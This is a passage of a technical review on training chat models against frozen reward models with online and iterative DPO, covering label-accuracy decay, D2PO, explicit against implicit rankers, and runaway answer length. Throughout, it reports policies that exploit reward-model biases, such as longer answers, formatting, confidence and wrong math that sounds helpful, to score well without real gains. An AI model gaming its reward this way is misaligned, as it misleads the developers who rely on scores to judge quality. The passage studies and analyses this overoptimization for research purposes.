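- **Contrastive Distillation.** The policy continues a snippet of Wikipedia text. The reward is the continuation's log-probability under a model with 1.3 billion parameters minus its log-probability under one with 125 million.
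- **Math Expressions.** The policy works out an arithmetic expression step by step. The reward is minus the edit distance between its steps and the correct ones, so a perfect answer scores 0.

These formulas make label accuracy easy to measure, but they don't measure writing quality. One response to a request for a time-tracking app earned 40 points on Unique Nouns, although it was a string of nouns with no sentences.

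Singhal and colleagues used small policies, with 1.3 billion parameters for Math Expressions and 125 million for the other three tasks. They also ran a more realistic test with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of chat prompts and rated answers. The gold standard in that test was either a 1-to-5 score from GPT-4 or the score from Eurus, a strong open reward model.

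### Better answers from a less accurate reward model

The team first compared three ways of using 50,000 gold-labelled comparisons collected before training. Offline DPO trained the policy directly on them. The other two methods trained a reward model on them and then froze it. In one, the policy generated two new answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the DPO loss updated the policy. In the other, PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores. The table gives each method's true reward at the end of training.

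| | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on fresh samples with a frozen reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO on fresh samples did best on all four tasks. It is iterative DPO with a frozen reward model, except that each round lasts only one batch and it samples just two answers per prompt instead of choosing the best and worst of several.

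Singhal and colleagues then checked the frozen model's labels against the formula on pairs from the current policy, leaving out ties. On most tasks, label accuracy fell as training went on, especially on Word Collector and Math Expressions. At some points it was about 50%, no better than chance.

The best method succeeded even though its labels became almost uninformative, because the final reward is the sum of every update's effect and the early updates used much better labels. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ equally in true quality and each update moves the policy a little towards the labelled winner. The average gain is then proportional to the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.6 at 80% accuracy, 0.3 at 65% and zero at 50%. As accuracy falls to 50%, the policy's initially quick improvement slows and then stalls, but the policy keeps what it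 has gained. It gets worse only if accuracy drops below 50%.

Offline DPO is also a weak baseline. Its labels are all correct, but they compare answers that the policy may no longer write, a handicap identified in the previous section. The fresh-sample loop may also have made more policy updates than offline DPO.

The table gives only final rewards, so it doesn't show whether any frozen run was better earlier in training. The experiment therefore shows that label accuracy decays, but not that overoptimization occurred.

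### Why accuracy alone does not predict quality

Real pairs differ in how much is at stake. The idealised policy from the first section makes this precise. Write r for the proxy score, v for the true value and t for the total amount of reweighting so far, so that π_t(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(t·r(x, y)). Differentiating the average true value gives

dE[v]/dt = Cov(r, v) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′)) · (v(y) − v(y′))]

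where y and y′ are two independent answers from the current policy. Each pair contributes its proxy gap times its true gap. The product is positive if the reward model ranks the pair correctly and negative if it ranks the pair wrongly. Label accuracy counts how many products are positive and ignores their size. Labels that always favour the higher score remove the size of the proxy gap from the early updates, but the size of the true gap still matters.

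In the three-answer example, this covariance is 0.18 at the start, when label accuracy is 96%. After one round, accuracy is still 84%, but the covariance has dropped to 0.02 and further training soon lowers the true value. Few labels are wrong, but each wrong one involves answer C, whose true value is 3 or 4 points below the other answer's, while ranking A and B correctly gains only 1 point. After two rounds, accuracy is 48% and the covariance is −0.40. When accuracy is near 50%, the true value can fall steeply, level off or even rise, depending on which pairs the reward model gets wrong.

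*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. Some reward errors do little harm because the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average and so usually doesn't gain probability. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. Training may get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time, and scoring it too low avoids this. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These usually predicted a model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

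They also prove that reward errors on an answer barely change the trained policy if the answer's starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. An overrated answer that makes up 1% of the starting policy's output might therefore be harmless in a short run but disastrous in a long one. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so it doesn't give a usable threshold for a real model.

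Quality can also collapse when every label is correct. On Word Collector, Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on 4,000 fresh comparisons labelled by the task's reward formula rather than a reward model. The final reward was 16.2 when they trained four times on each batch, but only 2.1 when they trained sixteen times. A fall in quality is therefore not enough to show that the labels are bad.

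### Updating the reward model with a few gold labels

Correct labels on fresh answers raised reward far more than additional labels on old ones. On Word Collector, 4,000 fresh comparisons led to a reward of 16.2, about twice the 7.8 that the loop had reached with a frozen reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons. But gold labels from people are expensive, so Singhal and colleagues proposed discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO), which uses a few of them to keep a reward model up to date.

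1. Train an initial policy and an initial reward model on a small set of gold-labelled comparisons, 1,600 in the artificial tasks.
2. Sample two answers per prompt from the current policy, rank them with the reward model and update the policy with the DPO loss.
3. After a set number of pairs, select a few of the recent ones for gold labelling. By default, these are the pairs with the smallest gap between the reward model's two scores.
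4. Update the reward model on the new gold labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and update the policy on them too.
5. Discard the stored pairs and return to step 2.

The policy learns mostly from the reward model's labels, but the reward model trains only on gold labels, so it isn't trained on its own mistakes. On the Word Collector task, Singhal and colleagues collected 2 gold labels for every 32 pairs that the reward model labelled. Earlier projects had also collected new comparisons partway through training, often at stages that Singhal and colleagues describe as ad hoc.

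A small score gap means that the reward model barely separates the two answers, so a gold label should be informative. But labeling the pairs with the smallest gaps first could miss the most dangerous mistakes. In the three-answer example, the reward model wrongly scores C above A by 2 points, its largest gap, so this rule would select that pair last. Random selection did about as well as the small-gap rule, and on Contrastive Distillation it did better. Random selection may therefore be the safer choice against overoptimization, although the experiments did not test this.

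D2PO did much better than a loop with a frozen reward model when both used the same number of gold labels. It also reached a higher reward on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation than DPO trained only on fresh gold labels, and it reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns. Its advantage on Math Expressions was unclear. With GPT-4 as the gold standard, D2PO improved more than the alternatives within a budget of 500 new labels, which cost $60 per run. However, the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern.

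The paper reports that D2PO reaches a reward of about 35 on Word Collector after 100 gold labels, while DPO on gold labels alone needs 300. The figure of 35 is almost certainly a mistake, because the maximum on that task is 30, the best gold-label run in the appendix reached 16.2, and the sample answers score between 6 and 18. The sentence probably describes Unique Nouns, where the frozen loop reached 33.2 and two sample answers score 35 and 40. If so, the threefold reduction in labels applies to the task that the paper calls the easiest to optimize.

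### Whether later pairs are simply harder to rank

Label accuracy could also fall because training removes the worst answers. The remaining ones may be closer in quality, and close pairs are hard for any reward model to rank. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models, found that its reward models were most accurate on pairs in which people had rated one answer significantly better, and that accuracy fell steadily as the two answers became more similar.

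If each score contains independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the reward model correctly ranks two responses whose true rewards differ by g with probability Φ(g/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s equal to 1, accuracy is 92% for a gap of 2, 64% for a gap of 0.5 and 53% for a gap of 0.1. If the gap shrank from 2 to 0.1 as the policy changed, accuracy would fall almost to chance even though the reward model's errors were no larger.

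If the rankings lost accuracy only because the policy's answers became closer in quality, the policy would plateau, since mislabelling two nearly equal answers does little harm. The policy can get worse when the reward model makes large errors on unfamiliar answers.

Singhal and colleagues saved the answers that the policy wrote during D2PO training and had both the original reward model and a continually updated one rank the same pairs. The updated model stayed above chance and sometimes became more accurate as training went on, while the original often did worse. This is their best evidence that the problem wasn't just that the pairs had become too close to rank, because in that case the updated model should have failed too.

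Rewards on Word Collector, Unique Nouns and Math Expressions are whole numbers, and the team left out ties. The true reward gap in each remaining pair could therefore shrink, but never below one point.

However, the original reward model in this comparison had trained on only 1,600 pairs and was poor from the start. In the first sixteenth of D2PO training, its accuracy was 60% on Word Collector, 48% on Unique Nouns and 43% on Contrastive Distillation. The updated model had also seen more labels in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of recent data from the benefit of more data. The much better model trained on 50,000 pairs never ranked these answers. Its accuracy declined on another policy's answers, where shrinking gaps might explain part of the decline. Researchers could separate the causes by comparing its accuracy on early and late pairs with the same true gap.

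The recency of the data seems to matter more than its quantity. In a separate test, the team updated the weak reward model on just five pairs from the early policy. Its accuracy on other pairs from that stage rose from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation and from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns. Five pairs carry very little information about a task in general, but they might correct a single feature that the model had been scoring backwards. Each test used 250 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the team calls the results inconclusive.

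On realistic text, with Eurus as the gold standard and a 7-billion-parameter policy, the updated reward model was earlier in training more accurate than the original, but by less than on the artificial tasks. This may be because a new word-counting pattern is easier to learn from a few labels than a change in the quality of chat answers.

Data from a deployed system also suggest that old reward models rank new answers poorly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that developers improved over many iterations in production. The reward models were about 55–60% accurate on batches of static chat comparisons collected after their training, and 50–55% accurate on interactive chat. Training on a new batch raised accuracy on it substantially, from 61.9% and 54.6% in one case, so these pairs could be ranked more accurately. But the batches may also have differed in their prompts, so the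 change in the policy may not explain the whole drop.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a more accurate frozen judge trains a better policy. The frozen judges were language models that read two stories and wrote a verdict. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of human-written Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story as the winner. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its labels to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then froze them. At every step, each policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and the frozen judge's preference between them was used in the DPO loss.

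An Answer-Only judge gives its verdict immediately, while a Thinking judge first writes out its reasoning. On human-written stories, the Thinking judge was more accurate at every size. But the Answer-Only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the Thinking judge's policy reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this 302-point gap means that the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's stories about 85% of the time. An untrained Thinking judge had an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 83.2% for the trained one, but its policy was rated 542 at step 460. The more accurate judge's policy therefore had a higher peak rating but a lower final one.

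This result also adds to the previous section's evidence on quality curves, since gold-rated quality rose and then fell when the policy was trained with the DPO loss, fresh samples and a frozen scorer. The rounds were again very short, because the policy wrote new stories at every step.

Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. Raychev and colleagues saved a Thinking judge at several points during its training and used each copy to train a policy. The copy with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test set produced a better policy than the final copy, which had 82.3%, so choosing the judge by test accuracy would have led to a worse policy.

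A natural explanation is that the Thinking judges lost more accuracy as the policies' stories moved away from human writing, but Raychev and colleagues could not confirm this because their stored data did not let them reliably match verdicts to individual stories. The gold judge may also have favoured the Answer-Only judges, since it was an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family. A different judge model, comparing the best stories from both sides, preferred the Answer-Only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to settle the question. A policy could also earn high gold ratings without writing varied stories. In the 4-billion-parameter comparison, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy had the same opening line.

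### The explicit reward model against DPO's implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward ranks answers less accurately than an explicit reward model on data that differ from the training data. To measure the gap, Lin and colleagues trained both on three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They tested each one on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets.

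Averaged over the nine combinations, the explicit model was 76.6% accurate on its own dataset and the implicit model 76.7%. On the other datasets, the explicit model was 66.3% accurate and the implicit model 63.5%. Even the explicit model lost about 10 points, so choosing the better kind of ranker avoids only a small part of the accuracy lost when the data changes.

These datasets differ in both prompts and answers, while policy drift changes only the answers. To test a change in answers alone, Lin and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, generated answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after iterative DPO, and used GPT-4 to label the pairs. The explicit model was more accurate on both sets of answers.

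The explicit ranker also led to better training results. The team's iterative DPO run from the first section used a frozen explicit ranker and ended with a length-controlled win rate of 13.86%. The same procedure with a frozen implicit ranker ended at 11.13%. Both runs started from the same point, and the gain with the explicit ranker was more than three times as large, although that ranker was only modestly more accurate on new datasets. But this was a single comparison on a small model, and the win rate did not fall with either ranker.

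Singhal and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a model can learn to judge answers more easily than it can learn to write them. A DPO-trained policy has to do both, so its implicit reward might be worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute this explanation with an experiment in which a model learned to judge answers without learning to write them. They trained an implicit and an explicit ranker to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit ranker was 99.3% accurate on new networks, slightly better than the explicit one at 98.0%, but the same model could not produce a single correct route.

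Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each reward depends on wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so raising it for one answer can lower it for a paraphrase. In a small experiment, both models learned to rank statements of agreement above statements of disagreement. On reworded versions, the explicit model ranked 100% of pairs correctly and the implicit model about 2%.

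When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, however, the implicit ranker did as well as the explicit one or better. Lin and colleagues found a similar exception. After training on one set of chat comparisons, the implicit ranker was 73.6% accurate on a reasoning test and the explicit one 62.0%, although the explicit ranker was more accurate after training on either of the other two sets. The explicit ranker's advantage is therefore most likely to hold when the prompts stay similar and the policy's answers change mainly in phrasing.

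The implicit ranker can also be updated, but the results depend on the method. In D2PO, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a separate DPO-trained model that learned only from gold labels, and it performed about as well overall. When they used the current policy as its own ranker, training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and went badly on Word Collector, probably because the policy was learning from its own wrong labels. This version did best on Contrastive Distillation, where the true reward is a difference of log-probabilities, much like the implicit reward.

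*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also supports keeping a separate reward model. Its algorithm alternates between updating a reward model on new comparisons and updating the policy, with a simulator choosing the preferred answers. The versions without a reward model performed somewhat better than offline training but far worse than the full algorithm.

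## Hundreds of sampling refreshes against one reward model, and the growth of answer length

Singhal and colleagues saw a frozen reward model lose accuracy on small policies and artificial tasks. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop with an ordinary chat model, sampling fresh answers up to 1,500 times. The model's scores on chat benchmarks roughly doubled or more than doubled, but its answers grew longer and it solved fewer mathematics problems than before training.

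### Chat scores after 150 to 1,500 refreshes

The policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the prompts were 1,000 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model kept frozen throughout, scored the policy's answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair.

Training ran for 1,500 steps. The team varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that writes the answers to the latest weights. Updating it every step gives 1,500 refreshes, every 5 steps gives 300, and every 10 steps gives 150. These are upper limits, because the team reported the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted proxy score, which may come from before the last step.

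Each refresh counts as a new round of iterative DPO, but these rounds were tiny. A step used about 32 prompts, so the longest rounds in the chat results covered 320 prompts, compared with 20,000 in the recipe from Dong and colleagues. The whole run went through the same 1,000 questions 48 times, for a total of about 48,000 prompts, fewer than that recipe used in three rounds. Hundreds of refreshes therefore don't imply an unusually large amount of training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing only every 100 steps made chat training too unstable.

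The reference model stayed fixed at the starting policy, so in the ideal case extra refreshes don't change the target policy. However, the DPO beta was only 0.01, which by the formula for repeated rounds gives the same target as ten rounds with a beta of 0.1 and a new reference model each round.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Two OpenAI models judged the answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

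| Training | Refreshes, at most | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 0 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 150 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 steps | 300 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every step | 1,500 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
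| GRPO | 1,500 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The paper's table appears to have two column headings swapped, so the arrangement here follows a later table in the paper that repeats some of the scores.

Refreshing the answers at all mattered much more than refreshing them often. The clearest exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where models scored 43.0 with a refresh every 10 steps and 50.4 with a refresh every step, with error margins of about 2 points.

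The table is good evidence that a frozen reward model can support large gains over hundreds of short rounds. It is much weaker evidence that quality never fell, because each row describes a single selected checkpoint. A policy that peaked halfway through training and then declined could have produced the same results.

### Two other large runs

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of open reasoning models, describes training a larger policy, with 49 billion parameters, for two iterations of 500 steps. A fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The loss was RPO (reward-aware preference optimization), a relative of DPO that also uses the size of the gap between two scores. Arena-Hard rose from 69.1 to 88.1. Every other benchmark the team used, including mathematics and science, also improved, except IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer obeys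 explicit instructions such as a word limit.

The NVIDIA team describes a trade-off between IFEval and Arena-Hard, and merged models to find a compromise. The final model's scores on these two benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to the effect of preference training alone. Still, the run shows that training against a general reward model need not damage math performance. The reward model was larger than the policy and the run was fairly short, either of which might have helped.

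The Allen Institute for AI had less success with online DPO, which *Tulu 3* (2024), its report on an open training recipe, lists among the methods the team tried and abandoned. The team trained a reward model on about 82,000 general preference pairs, then on further pairs about mathematics that included the policy's own answers. They used it to rank new pairs of answers to mathematics problems. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, improved little or not at all, and scores on the harder MATH benchmark got worse. Changing the sampling temperature and the KL penalty didn't solve the problem.

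The Tulu policy had already been through offline DPO, so it may have made the easy gains before the trial began. The team also stopped early, after what they call initial results, and reported no curve of proxy score against accuracy. The trial gives reason for caution about using learned scorers for mathematics, but it doesn't establish whether the policy passed a peak in accuracy or where that peak lies.

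### Why mathematics got worse

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on NuminaMath, a large set of math problems, replacing the reward model with a program that checked the final answer. The table compares these runs with chat training. AMC23 is a set of competition problems, and GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks.

| Training of the 8B model | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
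| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training lowered the MATH500 score by 12.4 points, far more than the reported error of 1.6 points on each score. The AMC23 result is less certain because the errors on its scores are around 5 points.

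One explanation is forgetting. Nothing in the chat data specifically protects mathematical skill, so the updates may damage it, even when the reward is correct. *Tulu 3* trained a model on GSM8K with an automatic checker, and average performance across benchmarks usually dropped as the model moved further from its starting point. The result of training on mathematics and then chat also looks like forgetting, because the policy lost all its gains and ended below the seed model.

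The other explanation is overoptimization. The reward model may give higher scores to answers to mathematics problems that sound helpful but contain mistakes, and the policy may have learned to write them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives reason to suspect this. It tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K answers. When the correct answer was verbose, the four newer models scored it above the incorrect one only 56% to 71% of the time. None of them was Athene, but general reward models can't be relied on to rank mathematics answers.

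The Tulu trial is also evidence that forgetting isn't the full explanation. Its training prompts were mathematics problems, yet MATH scores still fell, so a lack of mathematics in the data can't have caused that drop. Wrong labels are a more likely cause, although poor training settings could have had the same effect.

The policy in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment probably suffered from both overoptimization and forgetting. One could test this directly by using Athene to score the seed model's and the trained model's answers to the same MATH500 problems. If the average score rose while accuracy fell, that would be overoptimization. If both fell, the reward model would still be giving worse answers lower scores, and the cause would be forgetting.

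A limit on answer length is a less convincing explanation for the drop in accuracy. The chat-only run capped answers at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could discourage long solutions. But accuracy fell even further in the run that used mathematics first and then chat, which allowed 2,048 tokens.

Whatever the cause, training the chat policy on mathematics with an automatic checker repaired most of the damage. It brought MATH500 back up to 54.7 and raised Arena-Hard from 50.4 to 62.3. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and coding questions. If so, training against the frozen reward model had left errors in the policy's answers, and correcting them raised the chat judge's scores.

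### Judges with the same preferences as the scorer

The model trained on mathematics and then chat has the highest AlpacaEval score in the table and the lowest mathematics scores. It scores 78.8 on AlpacaEval, against 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but solves 33.3% of MATH500 problems, against 67.2%. The 8-billion-parameter model may well have become more pleasant to talk to than the 70-billion-parameter one, but such a wide gap on AlpacaEval could also mean that the judge rewards some of the same surface features as the reward model.

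The size of the policy's measured improvement depends heavily on the judge. Online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 55.8 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and by 30.8 points with GPT-4o. The win rate rose with both, so the improvement isn't peculiar to one judge, but the two models come from the same company and could share a bias.

Length control removes only one such bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models before and after DPO on a reward model's rankings. After DPO, the answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. These are individual examples rather than averages, but a judge that favors neat formatting would prefer such answers even after an adjustment for length.

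The model that judges a policy is sometimes related to the reward model used to train it. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model trained on GPT-4 rankings, then evaluated the trained policy with a version of GPT-4. Any preference the reward model picked up from GPT-4 would look like real quality in that evaluation. Tests with checkable answers, such as MATH500, avoid this problem but cover only a small part of what people ask a chat model to do. Human ratings would be a useful third measure, though people also tend to favor confident, well-formatted answers.

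### How a small preference for length compounds

In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, answers generally grew longer during training. They attribute this to the policy learning to exploit a length bias in the reward model.

Replacing the reference model each round multiplies even a weak length bias (see the first section). Suppose, for example, a reward model adds 0.02 points for every 100 tokens, and length is otherwise unrelated to the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer 200 tokens longer than an otherwise equally good one has only a 51% chance of winning.

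With a DPO beta of 0.1, one ideal round multiplies the odds of an answer ℓ tokens long by exp(0.002·ℓ), so every extra 100 tokens makes an answer 22% more likely relative to a shorter one. If the reference model is replaced each round, the factor after T rounds is exp(0.002·T·ℓ).

The effect on average length depends on how many long answers the policy could write in the first place. Suppose that lengths start out with an average of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 200, and follow a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail to the right. The average after T rounds is then

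4 / (0.01 − 0.002·T)

This gives an average length of 500 tokens after one round, 667 after two, 1,000 after three and 2,000 after four. At five rounds the denominator reaches zero and the average is no longer finite, so only a cap on length would stop the growth.

Growth speeds up because each round's gain is proportional to the variance of the lengths, which rises as long answers become common. If lengths followed a normal distribution, whose variance doesn't change under this reweighting, the average would rise by a steady 80 tokens per round. A real policy will follow neither curve exactly, but the example shows why a developer might see modest growth for two or three rounds and then a sudden jump.

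A fixed reference model wouldn't prevent this at the low DPO beta of the Meta chat runs, because the same tiny bonus would push the average length past any limit in a single round trained to its optimum. Real training moves towards that optimum gradually, which may be why answers lengthened over the run instead of immediately.

One-sided labels worsen the problem because the length bonus can determine which of two almost equally good answers wins. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike, length will determine the winner in more pairs.

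Not every reward model prefers long answers, and the preference can vary with the task. In the GSM8K tests of *One Bias After Another*, an older DeBERTa-based reward model was right 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models were all more accurate when the correct answer was concise. If a scorer favours short answers, the same process makes the policy's answers shorter.

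### A length penalty inside the DPO loss

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model with a frozen 34-billion-parameter scorer, Starling-RM-34B. Each round's policy became the next round's reference model. To restrain length, they added a term to the loss:

L = −E[log σ(β·m + α·(|y_w| − |y_l|))]

Here m is log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), the same difference as in ordinary DPO, and |y| is the number of tokens in answer y. α is set to 0.02.

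If the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, training ends when the expression inside σ equals the gap between the two scores. Moving the length term to the other side gives

β·m = [r(x, y_w) − α·|y_w|] − [r(x, y_l) − α·|y_l|]

The policy therefore learns as if the reward model had subtracted α for every token, or one point for every 50 tokens. This penalty also compounds, because the reference model changes each round. Lengths should stay steady only if α roughly matches the reward model's bonus per token. A smaller α would slow the growth without stopping it, and a larger one would make answers shorter every round.

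With one-sided labels, the penalty changes how strongly each pair affects the policy. At the start of a round, when m is zero, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer gets an update weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. A pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter gets σ(2), or 0.88, which is about seven times as much. The first pair still pushes the policy towards the longer answer, but more weakly. Subtracting the penalty from the scores before ranking would reverse some of the labels.

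The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with average length in characters. The team applied no penalty in the first round.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, plain iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

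Without the penalty, answers became four times as long as the starting model's. This policy would rank above the penalised one by raw win rate, although Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning in its answers. For example, its reply about why the moon is visible by day lists six causes, including equinoxes, and wrongly claims that the moon is always in the sky during the day.

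The first round used answers that came with the prompt dataset, Nectar. Only the last two rounds trained on the policy's own answers, labeled by the frozen scorer. This is therefore a short test of the loop, although it used full rounds rather than refreshing the answers every few steps.

Controlling length didn't prevent a loss of mathematical accuracy. Between rounds 1 and 2, the average proxy score of the policy's answers rose from −5.28 to −4.31 and the length-controlled win rate also rose, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7% to 66.4%. It ended at 65.8%, below the starting model's 72.0%. The length penalty also began in round 2, so the policy may have learned the reward model's errors about mathematics or omitted steps from its working to shorten its answers.

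On Arena-Hard, ordinary DPO scored 22.1 after one round, while three rounds scored 18.1 without the penalty and 20.7 with it. The fall from 22.1 to 18.1, while the AlpacaEval win rate was still rising, is at best suggestive evidence of overoptimization, because with 500 questions each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

The frozen reward model was still useful at the end of training. When Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers from the final policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the length-controlled win rate rose from 50.5% to 61.6%. The chosen answers were also about 300 characters longer on average, so the reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

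### Longer answers from more similar pairs

The scorer may not be the only cause of the growth. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with one round of DPO, changing one part of the setup at a time. With answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and GPT-4's rankings, the trained model's answers averaged 1,664 characters. Replacing GPT-4 with PairRM, a small fixed ranking model, barely changed the average (1,623). Replacing the dataset's answers with the policy's own raised it to 2,198.

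PairRM ranked the answers in both of the last two cases, so the change in answers caused the jump. Shen and colleagues suspect that the policy's answers are too similar. The average semantic similarity between winning and losing answers was 0.64 for the dataset and 0.86 for the policy. PairRM has trouble telling such similar answers apart, but the DPO loss still forces the policy to separate them. This fits the earlier argument that a small length bonus decides more pairs when quality is nearly equal, although Shen and colleagues didn't test whether length decided the labels.

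They then ran several rounds, keeping the total number of pairs constant. More and shorter rounds gave better benchmark results, but continued iterative training also led to much longer answers. To counter this, they changed the loss to

L = −E[log σ(β·(s_θ − (1 + α)·s_ref))]

where s_θ is log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) and s_ref is the same quantity for the reference model. This α isn't a price per token. When the reference model already finds the winner more likely than the loser, the loss demands a larger gap between them than DPO does. When the reference model disagrees with the ranker, it demands less. The complete AIPO loss also includes a term that keeps winning answers probable.

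The algebra offers another reason why this loss might shorten answers. Leaving out the extra term for winners, its ideal solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Every token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers usually have a lower total probability. Raising that probability to a power above one lowers it further. In Shen and colleagues' samples, the average log-probability per token was about −0.27, so each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability by about 0.27·α. The loss therefore contains a hidden length penalty. It also concentrates probability on answers that were already common, which is a drawback because the loop already tends to lose variety.

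On Mistral 7B, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% with answers averaging 2,423 characters. An earlier iterative DPO model with the same base model, prompts and ranker reached 26.4% with 2,736 characters. The new loss helped, but the answers were still far longer than those from offline training.

With SimPO, a loss that divides an answer's log-probability by its length, benchmark scores rose quickly over the rounds, but answers became much longer than with the other methods. Shen and colleagues conclude that normalising for length isn't enough to control answer length when a policy trains on its own answers.

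### Overoptimization with length under control

A policy that can no longer exploit a reward model through length can still exploit it in other ways. In offline experiments, Rafailov and colleagues tested the same kind of length penalty that Liu and colleagues later used, and it did not remove overoptimization. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but the penalised policy did worse than the unpenalised one at small distances from the reference model, and the penalty may even have made overoptimization worse.

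They also measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in smaller models and in policies that had stayed closer to the reference model. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. If this also holds for iterative DPO, length growth should be most informative early on. Once answers stop getting longer, the policy may be relying on features that are harder to measure.

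Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed such a shift with a frozen reward model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy on the MMLU benchmark didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

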